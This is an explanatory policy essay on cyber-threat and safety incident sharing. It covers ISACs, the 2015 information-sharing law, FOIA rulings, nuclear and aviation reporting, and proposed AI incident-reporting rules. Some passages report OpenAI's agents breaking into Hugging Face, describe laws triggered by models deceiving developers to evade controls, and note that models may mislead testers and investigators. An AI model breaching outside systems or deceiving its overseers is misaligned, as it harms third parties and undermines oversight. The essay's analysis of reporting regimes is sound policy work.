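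The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), most of the 16 sectors that the government classes as critical have at least one ISAC or a similar organization. Nine of the 14 federal agencies that GAO reviewed used the centers to exchange information with companies.

FS-ISAC charges its members dues that rise with the size of the firm. The Electricity ISAC belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which also writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid. A utility might hesitate to confide in a body that can penalize it, so NERC keeps the center's staff separate from its enforcement staff. GAO noted in 2023 that the Electricity ISAC and the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, received federal funding. In September 2025 the government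 ended its funding agreement for the Multi-State ISAC, which now charges fees.

Dues change the free-riding problem. In the earlier example of five firms, the pool had nothing to offer if nobody contributed to it. An ISAC funded by dues can hire analysts, buy commercial data and relay government warnings, so it can be worth joining even if most members share nothing. But expelling those members would reduce its income, so it has little reason to make them share.

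### How a report reaches the other members

Suppose a bank employee receives an email with a malicious attachment and a link to a fake login page. The bank's security team blocks the page and sends the ISAC the page's address, the sender's address and a digital fingerprint of the attachment. Security specialists call these facts indicators. Members can usually submit them anonymously or under their own names. The center's analysts check the report, remove details that point to the bank, compare it with other reports and alert the members, whose systems can then block the same page.

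The sender also gives the information a traffic-light label that limits who may see it. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the label definitions and last revised them in 2022.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individual recipients, such as the people at a particular meeting |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
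| Amber | The same people, and those of the organization's clients who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| Clear | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to pass the information further has to ask the sender. The labels are a convention with no legal force of their own, although a center can write them into its membership rules. A bank can circulate the address of a fake login page under a green label and describe how the intruders got past its defenses only in a red-label call. But the stricter labels make the information less useful. An engineer who hears a red-label warning is not allowed to repeat it to the colleague who runs the affected equipment.

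### What the 2015 Act protects

Companies' lawyers worried that sharing might break the law. A company that monitors its network may read private messages, competitors who exchange information may attract antitrust suspicion, and anything sent to a federal agency may become a public record. Congress addressed these worries in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which became law in December 2015. People often call the act CISA 2015, but it is separate from the agency CISA.

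The Act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Its definition of an indicator includes signs of hostile probing, methods of defeating a security control, weaknesses in a system and the harm an incident caused. A defensive measure is a technique or device that detects, prevents or reduces a threat. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat.

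In return, the Act bars lawsuits over monitoring a network for security purposes and over sharing or receiving indicators in line with its rules. It exempts such exchanges between private companies from antitrust law, but not price-fixing or the exchange of customer lists, the kind of abuse that Gal-Or and Ghose warned about. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), lists further protections. The shared information is exempt from federal, state and local public-records laws, and sharing it does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege. The Act also restricts what agencies may do with the information, and regulators may not use it to take action against a company's lawful activities.

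These protections cover only the act of sharing. If a hospital tells a rival which server sent it ransomware, patients cannot sue over that message, but patients whose records the attackers stole can still sue the hospital for poor security. According to Amir and colleagues, the legal risk that seems to make companies keep breaches quiet comes mostly from lawsuits over poor security, and the Act leaves that risk in place.

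*Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) describes a GAO report of November 20, 2026, in which experts said that uncertainty over liability is a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. The experts also said that the information-sharing law predates generative AI, which makes AI-specific threats difficult to report.

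### Lapses and extensions

Congress gave the Act a life of ten years, and it has since kept the law going through short extensions attached to spending bills.

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | Extended |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
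| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | Extended |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | Extended |

On November 23, 2026, the Act was due to expire in 18 days. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep a provision in the House's defense bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill, after a vote to start debate failed in July. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants any long renewal to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

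The lapses are a rough test of how much companies depend on legal protection. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange threat data, said in October 2026 that he had seen little change in sharing without a long-term extension, according to Bureaucracy Times. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* also describes the effect of the first lapse as apparently limited. The government helped by keeping its own sharing system open, as it had promised the day before the law expired, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025).

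This is a weak test, because the longer lapse lasted only six weeks and companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the law. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes the February extension as retroactive to the original expiry date, so companies that shared information during the lapses seem to be protected. Companies that exchange data under contracts may also depend less on the Act than those that send it to the government.

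Industry groups predict more damage from another lapse. Several associations wrote in a July 2026 letter, quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act. Gold Eagle is a new Treasury Department clearinghouse that works with industry to find and repair software weaknesses. These associations have campaigned for a renewal for more than a year, so their forecast deserves somewhat less weight. But it concerns sharing with government agencies, where the exemption from public-records laws matters most, and Daniel's impression may not apply there.

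### Audits of the government's automated system

The 2015 Act also required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up a way for companies to send indicators to the government. DHS opened Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016. Companies, agencies, ISACs and foreign partners connect their computers to it for free, and it relays what each one sends to the others in real time. CISA, a DHS agency, replaces the source's identity with an anonymous label and needs a company's consent to reveal its name to other federal agencies. Software checks for personal information and refers doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

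The DHS Office of Inspector General audits the system every two years, and the figures below come from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

| Year | Participants | Of which outside the federal government | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 223 | 4.6 million |
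| 2020 | 304 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants fell by 65 percent between 2020 and 2024. The volume of indicators followed a different pattern because it depended on one or two large contributors. It collapsed in 2022, when a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped contributing. A cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024 and supplied 89 percent of that year's indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83 percent in the collection for federal agencies.

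The real increase in 2024 also seems to have been less than tenfold. The total is the sum of separate collections, and the platform put more than 4 million items into each of the two large ones, so the same items were probably counted twice. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, roughly 40 percent more than in 2023. The platform passes on what its customers supply, so its share may come from many companies, but the system would still lose most of its volume if the platform left.

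In 2020, the year with the most participants and indicators, CISA had made limited progress on improving the quality of the information, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022). The office found that the information participants received was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", as quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. An analyst who receives an internet address with no date, sector or explanation of what it did has to guess whether to block it. CISA later began scoring its confidence in each item so that participants could filter out doubtful ones.

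For the latest audit, the auditors asked 135 participants for their views of the system. Only 10 replied, all of them private companies, and they called it useful. Companies that value a service are more likely to answer questions about it. None of the 25 federal agencies the auditors approached gave any feedback. The system costs about $1 million a month to run. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that CISA told earlier auditors it had spent $31 million in 2021 and $35 million in 2022 on information sharing as a whole, but that the agency had no detailed account of where the money went.

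### Barriers to sharing

For its 2023 review, GAO interviewed the 14 agencies and seven nonfederal bodies, including the two ISACs with federal funding. It asked open questions about what made sharing difficult and reported the answers that at least a third of the 21 gave. Thirteen mentioned a lack of funding and staff, and 13 mentioned limits on sharing classified or sensitive information. Ten said information arrived late, nine said it contained nothing they could act on, nine said too little voluntary sharing took place, and eight said they lacked relationships with the right people.

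These counts show which barriers came to mind in interviews, not how much each one matters, and two-thirds of the answers came from government agencies. Several of the complaints are about the government not sharing information with companies. One nongovernment body told GAO that the FBI had briefed it on a threat about five months after the threat was identified. Fewer than half of those interviewed raised the complaint about voluntary sharing, which bears most directly on companies' own failure to share information.

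Federal agencies also hesitate to share, even though they have no customers to lose. CISA officials told the DHS Office of Inspector General that agencies are reluctant to put information into the collection that companies can see, and that some will share only with other agencies. Some did not want to spend staff time preparing their data for outsiders, and others thought they had nothing of value to add. Organizations can therefore withhold information for reasons other than the first-discloser penalty.

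GAO also found that nobody was measuring whether sharing prevented attacks. It recommended that the National Cyber Director, the White House's adviser on cybersecurity, set measures based on outcomes. The director's office agreed with the finding but disagreed with the recommendation, which GAO still lists as open. GAO also recommended that CISA assess whether it uses the right mix of sharing methods, and lists that recommendation as only partially addressed.

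A later GAO summary, *Cybersecurity* (2025), is more favorable. It concludes that policies and actions under the 2015 Act have "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others. Its evidence is that agencies wrote the required procedures, built the tools, handled personal information properly and shared on time. These are reasonable things to audit, but an agency could do all of them and still circulate indicators that nobody used.

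### Who contributes, and what the data are worth

Most participants in the government's system appear only to receive indicators. In June 2018 Nextgov, a publication on government technology, reported that six organizations outside the federal government were sending indicators to the system, while about 190 were receiving them. On those figures, about 3 percent contributed. This is close to the result in the model of Gordon and colleagues, in which firms left to themselves share nothing.

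Some participants that share nothing probably have nothing new to report. A small water utility may never see an attack that a large security company has not already recorded, and the public figures do not separate participants with nothing to report from those that held something back. ISAC members may also behave differently from participants in a government system, because members know one another and can use the traffic-light labels to choose who sees what they share.

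*To share or not to share* (Mermoud et al., 2019) surveyed 262 members of Switzerland's national information sharing center. It looked for links between possible motives, such as trust and the expectation of something in return, and how often and how much members said they shared. Several of the motives were linked to sharing, which supports the idea that a center's design can encourage members to contribute. But the survey relied on members' accounts of their own behavior, and they have a reason to overstate how much they share.

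*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) directly compared the indicators sold by two leading commercial vendors. For the 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, only 2.5 to 4 percent of their indicators overlapped on average. When both vendors had the same indicator, one typically had it about a month after the other. Each vendor evidently saw only a small part of the attackers' activity, so pooling their data could in principle add a good deal.

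In 2020, security specialists set up the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to pool information about criminals exploiting the pandemic, and more than 4,000 people joined. In *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman and other colleagues found that the coalition mostly collected what industry sources had already published. Its automatic quality check rejected many of the web addresses that volunteers submitted. Existing services had already detected 58.4 percent of the addresses on its blocklist when it listed them, but only 25.1 percent of those that concerned the pandemic.

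Volunteers added the most on the subject that had brought them together, although addresses related to it made up less than 4 percent of the list. A sector center has a similar advantage if its members report attacks on their own industry, but loses it if the center mainly relays what commercial feeds contain. CISA officials mention the same problem for recipients. Participants told them they could cope with the volume of indicators but had trouble picking out those relevant to their sector.

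### Attackers' methods and members' own mistakes

The bank revealed very little about itself by reporting the fake login page. Criminals email links to such pages to thousands of companies, and nobody thinks less of a bank for receiving one. Members also gain from warning one another, because attackers who fail at one bank will try the next with the same tools. In the autumn of 2012, attackers flooded the websites of one large US bank after another with traffic, and the banks exchanged details of the attacks through FS-ISAC. They had no need to keep the attacks secret, because customers could already see that the websites were down.

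By contrast, companies fear that a plaintiff could obtain a candid report of a successful break-in. Such a report might show that an administrator's account lacked a second password check, that the security team ignored an alarm for eleven days, and that an executive had postponed the repair to save money.

| | Indicator about an attacker | Account of a member's own error |
|---|---|---|
| Typical content | Internet addresses, file fingerprints, wording of emails | What failed, who knew, which repair the company put off |
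| Who looks at fault | The attacker | The member |
| Effect of removing the name | Usually enough to hide the source | Often not enough, because the details identify the company |
| How long it stays useful | Often days or weeks | Until other members have fixed the same weakness |

Indicators are easy to share partly because attackers can easily replace them. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators by how much trouble it causes attackers when defenders learn of them. Changing a file so that its fingerprint no longer matches is trivial and moving to a new internet address is easy, but it is hard for attackers to change habits such as how they get into a network and move around it. Defenders therefore gain most from learning about these habits, but sharing that information also exposes the victim's weaknesses.

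Centers do handle some of these more sensitive reports. Members can describe their own incidents in meetings under a red label, and the 2015 Act defines an indicator broadly enough to protect at least part of what they say there. Outsiders cannot count these conversations, and the audits count only what passes through the automated system, so they probably understate how candid the members of a well-run ISAC are.

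Removing a company's name from a published account of an incident may not keep the company anonymous. In March 2019 an attacker exploited a known flaw in the firewalls of a power company in the western United States, and the company's operators repeatedly lost contact with generating sites for a few minutes at a time. NERC published lessons from the incident that September, including the advice to keep firewall software up to date, without naming the company. The following month E&E News identified it as sPower, a wind and solar operator, from documents obtained through a public-records request to the Department of Energy. The name came out through the report that sPower had been required to file with the department.

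A 2022 law will require companies in critical sectors to report their own serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, and the draft has been under review at the White House since October 1, 2026, Bureaucracy Times reports. The United States relies on voluntary sharing for information about attackers, but is slowly adding a legal duty for companies to report their own incidents.

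This division works less well for AI companies, because their own systems can be the attackers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the intruder's addresses, tools and methods were OpenAI's own. Hugging Face could describe them as any victim would, but for OpenAI, describing them meant disclosing its own failure. The planned information sharing center for AI could therefore circulate many warnings about outside hackers and still receive few reports about its members' own agents.

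## Laws and court cases on what stays secret

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from US federal agencies, but it does not cover private bodies such as INPO. But INPO sent its event reports to the NRC, on condition that the agency not share them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for its copies and sued when the agency refused. The courts took eight years to decide whether a regulator may keep such reports secret, and the case still matters to any confidential pool that shares its reports with the government.

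### The Critical Mass case

FOIA exempts commercial information that an agency obtained from someone else and that is "privileged or confidential", but it does not define "confidential". The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set a test in 1974 in a case about the accounts of companies that ran concessions in national parks. Information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in the future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it.

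Nobody argued that releasing the reports would hurt INPO competitively, so the case depended on what the NRC would lose. INPO said it would no longer volunteer the reports if they were made public. INPO and the NRC also argued that plant workers would speak less freely to INPO's analysts. Workers were willing to speculate about mistakes among people who understood nuclear plants, but might hesitate if their comments could publicly embarrass colleagues or the industry. Critical Mass replied that the reports already went to every US nuclear utility, some foreign ones, suppliers and an insurer, so adding the general public would make little difference.

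Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled for the NRC in 1986. The following year an appeals panel sent the case back to him in an opinion by Ruth Bader Ginsburg. INPO had not claimed that it would stop writing the reports or sending them to its members, and the NRC conceded that it could force plants to hand over the reports. Jackson ruled for the NRC again in 1990, this time because forced disclosure would damage the agency's working relationship with INPO.

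In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991), a second D.C. Circuit panel rejected that reasoning. The judges wrote that if friction with a supplier were enough, any company could make its information confidential by threatening to resist. They looked for evidence that secrecy made workers more candid and found only statements from NRC and INPO officials. No plant worker had testified, and it was unclear whether workers knew who would see the reports. The reports did not name workers, although an INPO executive had said that an informed reader could sometimes work out who was involved. The panel told the lower court to gather evidence from the workers themselves.

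The lower court never did so, because the full D.C. Circuit agreed to rehear the case and ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). Judge James Buckley kept the 1974 test for information that companies have to give the government. He created a simpler rule for information they volunteer, which is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. He reasoned that the government will get information it can demand whether or not it keeps that information secret, but that volunteers will probably stop cooperating if it betrays their confidence. Buckley called this "a matter of common sense", so the court did not need to know what INPO's interviewees would have done.

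Critical Mass objected that an agency and an industry could now conspire to hide information by agreeing that companies would volunteer what the agency had the power to demand. The group alleged that the NRC had planned a large expansion of mandatory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system instead. The NRC's record of its measures after Three Mile Island supports part of this, since the agency considered making the equipment database compulsory and then left it to INPO. Buckley answered that FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that gives the public the most information.

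That is a reasonable reading of the law, but the worry remains. If the NRC had demanded the equipment reports, it would have had to meet the stricter 1974 test to withhold them. The confidential pool seems to have partly replaced a public duty here, which is one way a pool can leave the public less informed.

Ginsburg, now in the minority, wrote that companies could make a whole category of information confidential simply by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and that no judge would check whether the custom was reasonable. She considered INPO's reports central to FOIA's purpose, because they would show how well the NRC did its job. She also cited a 1990 ruling that, under the old test, rejected the Food and Drug Administration's reasons for withholding animal tests and complaint surveys about silicone breast implants. The manufacturer had given the agency these documents voluntarily.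 They reflected badly on the product, and companies do not customarily publish such material.

The case therefore set a legal rule without good evidence on whether secrecy makes people more candid. The 1991 panel had asked for the most direct test of this that any court or researcher had proposed for INPO, but the 1992 ruling made the test unnecessary.

### The 2019 ruling

In 2019 the Supreme Court replaced both tests. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received from the federal food-stamp program. The lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because it had not shown that substantial competitive harm was likely. According to the Justice Department's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), Justice Neil Gorsuch found that dictionaries from the 1960s, when Congress passed FOIA, defined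 "confidential" as private or secret, with no mention of competitive harm. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

| Period | Information a company had to provide | Information a company volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 to 1992 | Confidential if release would make it harder for the government to get information or cause substantial competitive harm | Same test |
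| 1992 to 2019, in the D.C. Circuit | Same test as before | Confidential if the company customarily keeps it private |
| Since 2019 | Confidential if the company customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised privacy | Same test |

Justices Stephen Breyer, Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor would have required the agency to show genuine harm to the owner's business, beyond embarrassment. The majority left open whether the government must always have promised confidentiality. In guidance to agencies, the Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that a promise can be implied, for example by a long history of protecting similar records. If an agency tells companies in advance that it will publish their information, they cannot claim it is confidential.

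The ruling matters more for mandatory incident reports than for INPO's, which were already protected. Before 2019, companies that had to file reports could expect the government to release them unless officials could show that disclosure would cause harm. Now an agency can require a report, promise to keep it private and withhold it. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggests some companies may become more willing to give the government information as a result. But lawmakers who want mandatory reports made public now need to require publication in the law.

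One remaining check is that, since 2016, agencies have been able to withhold a record under most FOIA exemptions only if they reasonably foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects. In 2022, the federal appeals court in New York held in *Seife v. FDA* that for business records this means harm to the supplier's commercial or financial interests. An agency bound by that ruling would have to explain how releasing an old incident report would hurt the company that filed it.

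### What nuclear plants must publish

The public still had access to the facts of serious nuclear events after Critical Mass lost its case. The 1991 panel noted that INPO's reports contained "essentially the same objective data" as the public reports that plants had to file with the NRC. Critical Mass was seeking the industry's opinions about why things had gone wrong.

Under the reporting rule, *Licensee event report system* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a plant has 60 days after discovering an event to submit a written report, up from 30 at the time of the lawsuit. It must report any shutdown that its operating rules require, serious damage to a safety barrier, and most unplanned starts of emergency systems. It must also report anything that could have prevented certain safety systems from working, even if those systems weren't needed at the time, so many near misses are reportable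 by law.

The report must include a narrative that someone who knows nuclear plants, but not this one, can follow. It must give the cause, if known, of each failure or human error, the make and model of failed parts, the planned repairs and any earlier similar events at the same plant. It must also name someone the NRC can telephone. The rule leaves out many smaller failures. For example, if a pump fails while a backup in the same system is working, the plant generally need not report it under the rule on safety functions. INPO's database covers such cases.

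Members of the public use these reports. Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #3*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, showed activists how to search them by reactor, date or keyword as far back as 1980. His search for the two reactors at Sequoyah, in Tennessee, returned 1,404 reports. He warned that a full account may take two to three months to appear after an event. The NRC has since announced in an undated notice, *Licensee Event Report (LER) Search Notice*, that the search tool is temporarily unavailable, and directs readers to its general library, which according to Lochbaum holds such reports only from late 1999.

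The plants write the reports themselves. On one list of reports that may describe defective equipment, the NRC cautions that it has not verified that the events meet the legal definition of a defect (NRC, *Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance*). The public record can show that a valve failed and what the plant blamed, but not whether INPO then urged every other plant to replace that valve, or which plants ignored the advice. Readers can therefore judge the plants to some extent, but they can't judge INPO.

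### Confidential reports and public investigations in aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew, much as the lesson of Davis-Besse did not reach Three Mile Island.

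The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, including how those run by regulators differ from those run by other agencies.

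In NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic describes an event on a form with a detachable strip that carries their name. Analysts read the report and may call the reporter for details. They then date-stamp the strip and send it back, so NASA no longer holds the name, and remove other identifying details before adding the report to a database. If a report describes an accident or a crime, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached.

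If the FAA learns of the violation by other means, the stamped strip can protect the reporter from a penalty. The FAA can still record the violation but will not fine the person or suspend their license. To qualify, the person must have filed the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it, and must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. This safe harbor does not stop an injured passenger from suing.

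The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and publishes its evidence and its conclusion about the probable cause, naming the airline. Airlines and manufacturers help with the investigation. Federal law keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, but plaintiffs can still use much of the factual evidence that investigators collect. Companies therefore cannot keep an accident confidential, but they know that a jury will not read the Board's conclusion about its cause.

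NASA's system differs from a confidential pool in two ways. Anyone can read the database, so NASA keeps secret who made a report but not what happened. The people who file reports also risk their own licenses more than their employer's reputation. An airline that would rather say nothing cannot easily stop its pilots from writing to NASA, so the system partly avoids the first-discloser penalty, which falls on companies. The system also depends on having so many reporters that individual accounts are hard to trace. An engineer at one of six AI companies would be easier to identify.

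Airlines have something closer to INPO's pool in the FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program, which the nonprofit MITRE runs. Since 2007 it has combined flight data and employee reports from many airlines. Participants see the analysis, and FAA rules restrict public release of the underlying reports. But an airline that crashes an aircraft still faces a public investigation, even if it contributes to the program.

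### Reporting duties for AI developers

California, New York and the European Union have each written reporting rules for the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025, and New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's definitions more closely. The EU's AI Act sets a general reporting duty, and a voluntary code of practice for developers, which OpenAI signed, adds detail.

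| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Broadly similar events | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
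| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
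| Publication | Reports are exempt from the public-records law; anonymized annual summary from 2027 | Annual report by the new office | No routine publication of incident reports |
| Hugging Face breach | Officials said it did not meet the threshold | Law not yet in effect | OpenAI notified the authorities |

California's reporting threshold is high because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's agents injured nobody at Hugging Face. The clause on deception does not require an injury, but it excludes behavior that an evaluation was designed to bring out, and it requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent could therefore do expensive damage to several companies without creating a clear duty to report. The law also lets members of the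 public report to the state, so a victim can report an incident even when the developer doesn't have to.

New York's shorter deadline would not by itself have changed the result, because a developer that decides an event falls below the threshold has no deadline to meet. The state might have read the same words more broadly, but nobody has tested this. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticize the RAISE Act for defining the models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them. They think the risk depends instead on how much autonomy a system has, which tools it uses and where people deploy it. They also think the act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

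The EU's rules are broader and seem to fit the Hugging Face breach best, but they give the public no routine access to the reports. None of the three systems matches the nuclear rule, under which plants must report many events that hurt nobody and the public can read the reports, which name the plant. California's annual summary may show how many incidents developers reported, but the industry is so small that even an anonymized summary could either identify a company or leave out the useful details.

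A federal law could replace the state rules. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt the elements common to the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override the state laws. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on the proposal, Khan (2026) warns that Congress might cancel the state laws before the federal system could work. She notes that four years after Congress ordered rules on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

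Under OpenAI's plan, developers would write and publish their own transparency reports and decide what to remove to protect security or trade secrets. Khan considers those categories broad enough to cover almost anything. She suggests that developers also file a complete version in confidence with a regulator, and that someone decide disputes over redactions. The regulator could then see whether a company had removed a real secret or an embarrassing failure.

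### GovAI's proposals and the objections to them

GovAI's September 2026 brief makes seven recommendations for the state and EU rules. Besides covering near misses, it would extend reporting to incidents during training, evaluation and a developer's internal use of a model. Without this change, an agent's attack on a company might count for less under the rules if it happened during a test than if it happened while a customer was using the agent. The Frontier Model Forum's objection to broad duties applies here too, because agents under test often misbehave and regulators could receive far more reports than they can read. The nuclear rule suggests a compromise. It covers faults that could have disabled a safety function, but not every fault. Similarly, an AI rule could cover tests in which an agent reached a system outside the developer's control.

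GovAI would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It notes that the investigations after the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and limited in scope and left important questions unanswered. Aviation has the NTSB, but no AI regulator has a comparable staff, and most people who understand frontier models well work for the developers or recently did. An investigator would also have to see model weights, training methods and security weaknesses that a company has good reason to protect. Matias and Zhang add that training by trial and reward can give a model an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimize this. An investigation that relied heavily on an agent's own account could therefore reach false conclusions.

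One recommendation would require developers to preserve specified data, and another would make an agent's actions easier to trace to their source. Stored logs could contain customers' private conversations and would give plaintiffs more records to request. Deleting logs after a month would reduce both problems but make a company's failures harder to understand. Tracing is hardest for models that anyone can download, because their developers cannot see what other people do with them. A user with bad intentions could remove an identifying label.

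GovAI also proposes to pilot safe harbors for candid, early reports. An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggests that regulation protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. The usual objection is that a safe harbor can let a careless company escape responsibility, leaving the people it harmed worse off. How serious this is depends on what the safe harbor covers. The FAA waives a penalty, the law on NTSB reports keeps one document out of court, and the 2015 Act on cyber threats bars lawsuits over the sharing itself. All three leave an injured person free to sue over the original harm. A pilot could copy these limits, but developers who mainly fear lawsuits over the original harm might then gain little by reporting.

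*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also describes a financial incentive for a voluntary scheme. Developers would pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. In the earlier example of five firms, a firm lost 2 by reporting an incident and risked losing reports worth 16 by hiding one, so the pool had to catch more than one in eight firms that hid incidents for reporting to be the better choice. If each firm also stood to lose a deposit of 20, a firm that hid an incident would risk losing 36, and the pool would only have to catch more than one in eighteen.

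The deposit also helps the pool get started. In the original example, a firm lost nothing by being excluded when no other member was reporting, so the pool could stay empty however strict its policing. With a deposit at stake, even the first firm does better by reporting, if the pool would catch more than one in ten silent members. The companies would have to trust whoever held the money to judge good faith fairly, and they could refuse to join.

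Finally, GovAI wants developers to plan how they will fix failures, regulators to check that they follow through, and the lessons to reach the whole industry. INPO does something similar when its teams check whether plants have acted on its notices. This is arguably the most important recommendation for safety, since reports prevent harm only if someone acts on them. But a detailed account of a weakness may also help an attacker, so regulators would have to share some lessons with other developers before making them public.

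### The federal talks of November 2026

President Trump's AI task force discussed incident reporting on November 12, 2026. According to an administration statement quoted by CNA, the task force's vice chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Members also discussed how to encourage companies in critical sectors to disclose weaknesses and attacks "without fear of legal consequences".

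As described, the legal protection would go to potential victims, such as banks and power companies, while the standards would apply to AI developers. A bank attacked by an AI agent might therefore be protected, but the agent's developer might not be. This would encourage reports from those most likely to notice an attack. Developers would be as reluctant to report as before, although they would have less to gain from silence if they expected victims to report. The administration has not published a draft of either measure, and the statement leaves unclear whether the reporting standards would be voluntary or the reports public.

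### Antitrust limits

Rivals that exchange information must also consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanges between competitors can be legal, and courts judge them by what the companies shared, how recent and specific it was, how concentrated the industry is, and whether the exchange weakened competition. A bank's warning about a fake login page raises little concern, but a detailed report on an AI model could raise more if it mentioned the planned release date, the price or a shortage of computing power.

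A report can usually explain why a safeguard failed without these facts. Lawyers for a pool typically write rules on what members may discuss, and a neutral body can remove commercial details before circulating a report. Frontier AI calls for more care than banking because a few companies hold much of the market and their current technical plans are among their most valuable secrets. The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption covers exchanges about cybersecurity threats. It probably covers a report of hostile hacking through an AI system, but it less clearly covers a report of a model that misled its testers without attacking anything.

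Members run a greater risk when they agree on what to do next. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four large US carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used a joint program on pollution controls to avoid competing to install such controls. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing, under terms that restricted their exchange of confidential technical information. AI developers that learned of a shared weakness might similarly agree to delay their next models. The delay could be wise, but competitors who jointly hold back products take a serious legal risk unless the government has approved the plan.

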